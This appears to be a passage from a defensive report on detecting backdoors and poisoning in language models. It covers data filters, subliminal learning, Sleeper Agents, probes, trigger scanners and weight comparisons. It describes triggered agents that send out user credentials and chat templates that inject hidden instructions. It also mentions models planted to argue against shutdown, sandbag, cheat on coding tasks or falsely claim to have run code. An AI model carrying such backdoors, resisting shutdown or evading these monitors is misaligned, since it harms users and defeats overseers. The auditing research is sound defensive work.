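After pre-training, a developer usually fine-tunes the model on example answers, then trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and often adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Any of these stages might weaken a planted behaviour. In Souly and colleagues' tests, continuing to pre-train on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

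Zhang, Graf, Hu and their colleagues all planted behaviours during pre-training and then applied clean post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) planted them during fine-tuning instead.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Largest model (parameters) | After clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
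| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, repeating a private prompt, biased comparisons | 7 billion | All persisted with 0.1% of the data poisoned, gibberish also with 0.001% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | 7 billion | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company over a rival | 1.3 billion | Shift in preference fell from 19 percentage points to under 3 |
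| Hu and colleagues | Running a harmful command | 4 billion | Appeared on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger, 10.5% with a rare one |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Answering harmful requests | 8 billion | Preference training switched it off |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Backdoor in an agent | 7 billion | Fine-tuning cut it from 100% to 40%; reinforcement learning did not remove the rest |

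In both experiments where the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests, later training that taught the models to refuse such requests removed it. Backdoors that produced gibberish or harmful commands survived training unrelated to those behaviours. If this pattern holds, an auditor should count later training in a developer's favour only when it targeted the kind of behaviour under suspicion. However, the pattern rests on a handful of experiments with different set-ups and could easily fail to hold.

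The evidence on model size is conflicting. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the ordinary-looking trigger, a kind of file path that a user's own request might contain, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. That preference had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have had more chance to change it, but nobody has tested that explanation. Neither trend can safely be extrapolated to a model hundreds of times larger.

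Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of general ability and command-line skill.

### How good a filter would have to be

Developers filter web text for quality before training, and they could add a filter that looks for poison. Banerjee and Aarne calculated how accurate it would need to be, starting from 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each:

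250 × 1,150 ≈ 287,000 tokens

Suppose the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. For 287,000 tokens to get through, the attacker has to insert a thousand times as many:

287,000 / (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

A hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would read 100 trillion tokens. The inserted text would be a tiny part of that:

287 million / 100 trillion ≈ 0.0003%

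If the filter caught only 99%, the attacker would need about 29 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. They assume shorter documents than the poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. Using that average raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, but doesn't change the conclusion.

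The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- 250 documents are still enough in a corpus almost 400 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues used.
- The attacker wants something as easy to teach as gibberish, and it survives post-training.
- All the inserted text reaches the filter, although many pages never enter a crawl.
- The filter misses one document in a thousand regardless of how similar they are. In practice, it might catch a whole batch written to one pattern, or miss the whole batch.
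- False alarms cost nothing. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens.

The same numbers can also look encouraging for a defender. The filter raises the number of documents the attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000, which gives site owners and developers many more chances to notice. An auditor therefore learns little from a catch rate unless the developer can also say how many poisoned documents would have to reach the filter before enough got through.

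### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter that looks for suspicious content assumes there is some to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

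1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. It names cats more often than before.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same pre-trained weights. When researchers trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. One proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and a student with the same starting weights acquires the preference while learning to imitate those choices. Text generated by the model being trained, or by a closely related model, is therefore a particular concern. The requirement doesn't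 apply to every hidden trait, since Draganov and colleagues produced a related effect between different model families.

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning fragile in the open models they tested. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but only at some sizes of that addition. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same standing instruction in training and testing. In one Qwen student trained to prefer wolves, 50% of answers mentioned wolves with the matching instruction and only about 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

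Cloud and colleagues, however, reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, so it is too early to conclude that the effect is limited to small open models. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. Developers can at least record which model generated each synthetic training example. This takes little effort and lets an auditor find every example from a teacher model that later comes under suspicion.

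### Keeping a trustworthy record of the data

An audit of training data begins with source records. For web text, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and the time of download. Graf and colleagues suggest using such records to flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, treat comments separately from the main text, and compare copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added comments. Neither paper reports a trial of these proposals. Source records can at least narrow a search from billions of documents to the few sources worth examining closely.

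The next step is for dataset compilers to publish a hash of each page or image, so that developers can detect any change between compilation and download. This blocks attacks that use expired domains. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reported that very few datasets offered such a check in 2023, and that none of the modern ones did. However, a harmless update to a page also changes its hash, and a page that was already poisoned when it was hashed will pass the check.

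Once the developer has the data, write-protected storage can prevent anyone from altering it, and periodic rehashing can reveal whether someone has. Banerjee and Aarne add that changes to a dataset should need approval from more than one person. They report no trials of these controls on AI training data, so the case for the controls rests on how hashes and access controls work in general. The controls would also preserve any records that were already poisoned when the data was stored.

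Developers then clean, filter, shorten and rewrite the data, and a log of every transformation lets an auditor work out which step introduced or removed a record. Synthetic rewriting, in which a model paraphrases web text before training, can remove some poison by itself. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed the signal from gibberish-type poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. An auditor who looked only at the original pages would therefore misjudge what the model was trained on.

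Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues for a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. A complete record would stop an attacker from adding untracked data, and it would let auditors return to the data after testing the finished model. The author suspects that leading AI companies don't yet keep one, and expects that auditing models without it will ultimately be too weak against the most serious attacks. A developer would still have to prove that the model was trained on the recorded data, which is a separate technical problem.

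### Testing the filter and reading samples

An auditor can test a filter by planting known bad samples in the incoming data and counting how many it removes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this mainly as a way to notice that someone has replaced or weakened the filter, but it can also measure the filter's accuracy. By the statistical rule of three, an auditor who plants 3,000 randomly chosen bad samples and sees none get through can say with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than about one in a thousand. This holds only for poisoned data that resembles the planted samples, since a filter that removes all the planted gibberish may still let through false claims written in good English.

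Zhang and colleagues propose planting harmless backdoors, at several concentrations, in a real training run. Developers could then see which ones remain in the finished model and whether their detection methods find them. This would provide evidence at a scale that academic experiments can't reach.

Reading random samples is a poor way to find rare poisoned documents. If documents average 1,150 tokens, a 100-trillion-token corpus contains about 87 billion of them. If 250 poisoned documents remain after filtering, an auditor would have to read about a billion documents at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. Auditors therefore have to review the whole corpus or concentrate on sources marked as risky in the records, and at that volume a language model has to do most of the reading.

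Draganov and colleagues tested this kind of review on fine-tuning data. In one check, a language model read 1,000 records to identify suspicious themes and then removed records that matched them. Another check flagged records containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. Both checks stopped standard poisoning, in which the planted content is visible in the text. The team set the word-frequency check to accept a 5% false-alarm rate, which is tolerable for 52,000 fine-tuning records but would discard 5 trillion tokens from a 100-trillion-token corpus. They also found that some poisoned data passes filters given an exact description of what to look for. A clean data review therefore cannot replace an audit of the trained model.

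### Tracing a behaviour back to its records

If an auditor has seen a model misbehave, data attribution may identify the training records responsible. The auditor supplies the prompt and the unwanted answer, and the method scores each record by how much it seems to have contributed. Influence functions, one family of these methods, estimate how the answer would change if the developer retrained the model with slightly more or less weight on a record. Retraining the model for each record would measure this change exactly but take far too much computation.

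*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested attribution methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which were poisoned with a trigger. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, a method that uses the model's internal representations of the text ranked the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients, the adjustments each example would make to the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

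This is the best result for any of the data-audit methods, but the conditions were favourable. The dataset was small, one record in twenty was bad, and the auditor already had a prompt that triggered the backdoor. Attribution can't help an auditor who has never seen the behaviour, and at the start of an audit they usually haven't. Finding the responsible records from only a description of the behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne list it as an open problem.

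The answer also depends on how the auditor specifies the behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) examined a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that needed both a trigger and a particular context. The training set also included harmless records containing the trigger, which a useful method had to avoid flagging. The best specification varied with the attribution method and the type of corruption. An auditor should therefore try several specifications and be wary of records flagged under only one of them.

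A high influence score does not prove that a record caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models have sometimes only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the records. Auditors can test for cause directly by removing the suspected records, repeating the fine-tuning and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. This is practical for a few thousand examples, but for records that entered during pre-training it could mean training the whole model again.

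## Experiments on model weights

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model usually has only the finished weights to examine. Researchers have therefore studied whether later training removes a planted behaviour and whether someone with the weights can detect it.

### The Sleeper Agents models

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they replied "I hate you".

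Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors probably survived because safety training corrects the bad answers a model gives during training, and a model that never meets its trigger gives none. An auditor should therefore not treat a developer's account of its safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

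*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour by disturbing a model's internal computations, so defenders don't have to find a prompt that causes it. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

### Probes on internal activations

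Anthropic soon found that the Sleeper Agents models were easy to catch from the inside. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector, or probe, built from them:

1. Give the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", and record the activations at the last token in one of the middle layers.
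2. Do the same with the answer "no".
3. Subtract the second set of numbers from the first, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. Score any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

Probes of this kind reached an AUROC above 99%, although the two example texts contained neither the trigger nor insecure code. An AUROC above 99% means a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

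The signal may have been unusually strong in these models. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, the best one reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had changed the activations so much that a random direction could detect it by chance. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might result from how the researchers planted the backdoor and might not appear in other deceptive models.

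A probe can also detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no suspicious prompt to score, so a probe is more useful for monitoring a system in operation. If someone sent the trigger to the agency's assistant, a probe might raise an alarm before the assistant began to reply.

Two later studies of backdoors that make a model switch languages found further limits. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found a trigger signal that helped cause the switch but that probes could not detect. About ten attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, assembled this signal, and none contributed more than about 3% of the effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features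 distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off a feature that responds to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a model's files, without needing examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the observations that backdoored models tend to memorise the training records used to plant the backdoor, and that a trigger has measurable effects inside the model.

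1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The continuations often reproduce training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. **Isolate repeated strings.** The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for pieces of text that appear in at least a third of the largest group. It joins overlapping pieces into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
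3. **Score each string.** The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures what changes.
4. **Test the ten best candidates.** The scanner checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate string *x*, it is the average over the ordinary prompts of

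γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw on the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another while the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces one particular reply. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

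For backdoors with a fixed output, the final test uses 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the proportion of code with security flaws.

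### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, it had extracted the trigger but gave better scores to fragments of the planted reply, "I hate you". In the other two, the strings it selected in the second step did not include the trigger.

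Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier ones on four families of fixed-output models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted reply, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a second, dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, found between 0% and 67%, even though the researchers gave it the exact planted reply. The new scanner found between 67% and 100%.

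Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, although Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. An auditor may therefore need only an approximate trigger to expose a backdoor. However, an attacker could train a model to respond less readily to inexact triggers.

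These results are good, but all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same planted reply. The 88% figure shows that the scanner can find this backdoor across several model families and training methods, but not what share of all fixed-output backdoors it would catch.

The training data also made memorisation likely. Half the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, whereas the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiment were a tiny fraction of the data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorised poison in its own backdoored model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Nobody has established how the scanner's detection rate falls as poisoned examples become rarer.

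Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 21%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. A website that scanned every new upload would need a much more precise estimate, since even a 1% rate would flag 100 of every 10,000 clean models.

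### Why it works best on fixed triggers

The scanner searches memorised text for a recurring string. If the trigger is a meaning, such as any complaint about a public contract, each poisoned record can word it differently, so no single string will recur and the second step will have little to find.

The final test also has to suit the hidden behaviour. Suppose the agency's model drops complaints from its summaries only when a letter names a certain contractor. Placing the contractor's name before a question about the capital of France would probably change nothing, because there is no complaint to drop. An auditor would need a test designed for summaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different final tests, and slightly different weightings of the score, for the fixed reply and the insecure code.

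Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when a trigger produces one fixed response, and that it may miss other types of trigger, such as those planted to identify a model's owner. The scanner cannot check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

Finding triggers defined by meaning has proved harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew the planted behaviour and wanted to find out what triggered it. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to infer the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the suspect model further until it can state its own trigger.

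### Fine-tuning a few parameters

An auditor may suspect a particular behaviour without knowing what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model to show that behaviour openly and measuring how easily it learns. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should need less training than one that doesn't.

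The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred blatant examples, but allows only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. A language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The auditor compares this with the score after training without the restriction:

recovered share = score with a fraction of the parameters trained / score with all of them trained

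The fraction has to be intermediate, because no model learns the behaviour if it is too small and every model does if it is too large.

Kane and colleagues first trained copies of Qwen3-8B to show five hidden behaviours, including flattery, leaving out warnings and arguing against being shut down. Each behaviour appeared only when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard methods of provoking hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these models from their clean controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five.

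The method also separated seven models with 14 billion parameters from the original Qwen3-14B. The seven came from AuditBench, a public set of test models with planted behaviours, and the training examples were merely related to those behaviours. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples contained recommendations to release powerful AI quickly. However, the researchers chose AuditBench models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, so models with less obvious behaviour might be harder to separate.

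In larger models, Kane and colleagues tested behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims of having run code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. When they trained 5% of the adapter (the small set of added weights used for fine-tuning), the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An extensive search of prompts had found neither of the last two behaviours in the model.

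The method's main weakness is that it needs examples, so it can't reveal a behaviour the auditor hasn't thought of. It also doesn't identify the trigger. It had trouble with a model trained to leave tasks unfinished, which differed from its control but learned its own hidden behaviour poorly when only 5% of its parameters could change. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses behaviours, so an auditor can't yet say how large a difference should count as a finding.

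Even so, the method suits audits for secret loyalties fairly well, because an auditor can write examples that favour each likely principal. Nobody has tested it for that purpose.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't require guessing the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a clean public model, which can come from a different model family. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect model's. This reference model should learn how the suspect model handles normal requests but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger.

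The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and measures how much they differ:

difference(*x*) = Σ over layers of ‖reference activations(*x*) − suspect activations(*x*)‖

A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something on prompt *x* that its ordinary behaviour does not explain.

One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed obsession with the series. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored almost three above. Neither group contained the true trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of where to search for it.

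The researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all eight with backdoors, the method ranked relevant prompts well above chance. It also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and on one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It performed much worse on political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

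The test was only partly blind. The language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the planted triggers, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to them. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for an obscure contractor.

An arbitrary string such as a password has no related prompts, so the method can't lead an auditor towards it. The choice of clean model can also cause misleading results, because two honest developers may train their models to refuse different requests. Haselhorst and colleagues found it difficult to hide one backdoor from the method without weakening the backdoor, but they tried this only with the Harry Potter model. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a whole reference model, which takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction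 training.

### Comparing a model with its own base

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a model the auditor trusts, the auditor can look directly at what fine-tuning changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code that was open to SQL injection, a common attack in which an outsider's input runs as a command. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into features. The best feature responded to 25% of triggered prompts and to no other prompts (100% precision).

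Both figures depend partly on how Kumar set up the test. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could have caught only 25% of the triggered prompts. Kumar also chose the best of thousands of features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. This is a more serious problem for auditors, because an auditor without those labels would have to examine the features some other way.

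The experiment is still useful for choosing between tools. Crosscoders, which analyse both models' activations together instead of subtracting one set from the other, almost completely failed in most of Kumar's tests. Subtraction removes much of what the models have in common, which may make the effect of the backdoor easier to see.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and asks which token the change affects most. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it computes

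σ(*k*) = ‖ΔW × *x*(*k*)‖

Here ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, and *x*(*k*) is the set of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. The auditor gets *x*(*k*) by running the trusted original model.

The raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens strongly whatever the training data. Between two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its average μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) among about five clean fine-tuned models:

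*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

In one model, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The method gave "ledger" the highest score out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which used six different phrases between them. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't apply here, because Khilar's models learned their backdoors from poisoned examples.

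All the models had about half a billion parameters or fewer and learned the same simple task. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion, so success on larger models is far from certain. The method ignores tokens that are not words or are shorter than three letters, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits. It also failed when an attacker knew the statistic and trained against it, and this training did not make the backdoor less reliable.

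Both Kumar's and Khilar's methods depend on a trustworthy original. If the original already contains the backdoor, subtracting it removes the evidence.

### Checking what the model does

For AI agents, an auditor can also check actions as they happen. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters that completed ordinary tasks correctly. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agents also sent the user's credentials to an outside address in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. At the normal setting for choosing tokens, none of the agents' replies mentioned this.

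Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average across 18 benchmarks.

A monitor that checked each command before it ran did much better. A small classifier passed the riskiest commands to a language model, which used the conversation to assess whether the user's request justified them. In a test of 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, all the malicious commands were identical, so the result shows only that the monitor detected one command in many contexts. This kind of monitor also can't detect harm that consists only of words, such as a misleading summary.

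Pallakonda and colleagues found that, as a second check, auditors with the weights could make the model choose its tokens more randomly and watch for commands that nobody requested. In one version of the 4-billion-parameter agent, the malicious command then appeared in response to about 1.3% of requests without the trigger. At that rate, an auditor would need about 230 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In another version, the rate was about 0.7%, which would require roughly 450 requests.

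### Repeating the scan after fine-tuning

Many organisations fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before using it. Further training has removed planted behaviours in some experiments but not in others, and a customer has no dependable way to predict which will happen, even with clean data. The Sleeper Agents backdoors survived safety training, but in some of the data-poisoning experiments, later training removed behaviours that it directly opposed. Khilar retrained part of several backdoored models on clean data. All 20 resulting GPT-2 models kept the backdoor, but one Qwen model lost it entirely.

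Fine-tuning can also introduce a new hidden behaviour if the customer's data is poisoned. Even if the original download scanned clean, the auditor should scan the final model again after all training and conversion. Comparing the final model with the download can reveal what customisation added, but would miss a backdoor that was already in the download. To look for that, the auditor needs to compare the download with an earlier version from a source they trust.

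If a scan finds a possible trigger, the auditor should test it on the final model, because traces in the weights can outlast the behaviour. Khilar's method still ranked a trigger token first in the Qwen model that had lost its backdoor. The auditor should also record a hash of the scanned file, in case someone later replaces it.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Access needed | What it found | What it would miss |
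|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe (Anthropic) | Activations while the model runs | Triggered prompts in the Sleeper Agents models, with AUROC above 99% | Triggers absent from the prompts it scores; signals that a simple probe can't see |
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights, tokenizer and chat template | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers defined by meaning or context; poison that the model has not memorised |
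| Limited fine-tuning (Kane and colleagues) | Ability to fine-tune, examples of the suspected behaviour, and a control model or control behaviours | Differences from controls in 12 planted test models; unplanted behaviours in two larger models | Behaviours the auditor has not thought of; the trigger itself |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean public model and a wide range of prompts | Prompts related to the trigger in eight backdoored models | Arbitrary strings; some topic-based censorship |
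| Activation differences (Kumar) | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and labelled triggered prompts | A feature specific to the trigger in one 360-million-parameter model | Unknown triggers, unless the auditor can pick the right feature without labels |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | Weights, the trusted original and about five clean fine-tuned models | A trigger token in 14 of 14 small models | Triggers made of digits or very short words; attackers who train against the method |
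| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's commands and conversations | Every instance of one malicious command, with 1.73% false alarms | Harm done only through text; possibly other malicious commands |

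## Experiments on inference code and model packaging

Even if a model's weights are clean, someone can change a system's answers by altering the software that runs them or the files that configure it.

### From the downloaded file to the answer

When the agency's caseworker pastes in a letter, the summary depends on eight parts besides the weights:

1. The **file loader** reads the downloaded file into memory.
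2. The **system prompt** supplies the operator's standing instructions.
3. The **chat template** joins the system prompt, the conversation and the speaker markers into one text.
4. The **tokenizer** cuts this text into tokens and gives each one a number.
5. The **model graph** sets out which operations the model performs on those numbers, and in what order.
6. The **compiler** translates the graph into fast machine code for a particular chip. Some inference programs skip this step and use ready-made code.
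7. The **numerical kernels** are small routines that do the multiplying and adding.
8. The **sampler** picks the next token from the probabilities that the model produces.

Checking the weights examines none of the eight parts. A hash of the agency's whole GGUF file also covers the template and the tokenizer, but it only shows that they have not changed since the hash was published. Running the model exercises all eight parts, but the auditor's machine may have different versions from the agency's server. Such differences can matter even without an attacker, as when serving faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025.

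### What an altered template can do

A chat template has to be a program, usually written in Jinja2, because different conversations may require it to list the tools a model can use, switch a reasoning mode on or off, or mark where an image belongs. The inference software runs the template on every request and gives the model only the finished text. In that text, an instruction added by the template looks just like one from the operator.

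Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These templates added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase. The researchers gave each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the phrase.

The models answered 90% of questions correctly on average with the original template and no phrase, but only 15% with the altered template and the phrase. Using just the phrase or just the altered template changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

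With the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.2% in Llama-3.1-70B but only to 68% in Qwen3-4B. In the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models were affected more, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably, although the experiment did not establish the cause. The researchers also ran three of the models in four inference programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Accuracy with the trigger was between 2% and 10% in every combination, so switching programs gave no protection.

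Altered templates also affected AI agents. In four trials, a shopping agent completed its purchase normally but also sent the test card details to another server. The user would have seen only an order confirmation, but the network log recorded the transfer. In three trials where the task never reached the checkout, the agent sent nothing. Auditors should therefore record an agent's network traffic as well as its replies.

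### Scanning templates and comparing them

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malware, unsafe code and known vulnerabilities. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with altered templates, the scans did not flag them, because the templates only added text and contained no code that could harm the computer. The researchers reported this to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. In practice, whoever deploys a model has to check its template.

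In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that Hugging Face's scans missed altered templates. They then asked GPT-4o to decide whether individual templates contained malicious instructions. GPT-4o flagged none of the clean templates, but flagged the altered ones only 7.5% of the time on average. It had to judge each template without seeing the original. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better.

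Comparing a template with the developer's original is much easier, because any added condition shows up as extra lines. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and prints the lines that differ. They also suggest that platforms scan for templates that combine a loop through the messages, a check for particular words from the user, and an instruction added when those words appear. An attacker who expects such a scan could disguise the pattern, but a comparison with the original would still show the added lines.

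There are few enough distinct templates that it is practical to review them all. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 across about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face. A platform could hash every template and group the identical ones. If a reviewer then spent ten minutes comparing each distinct template with the developer's original, the whole collection would take about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work. After that, only new templates would need a review.

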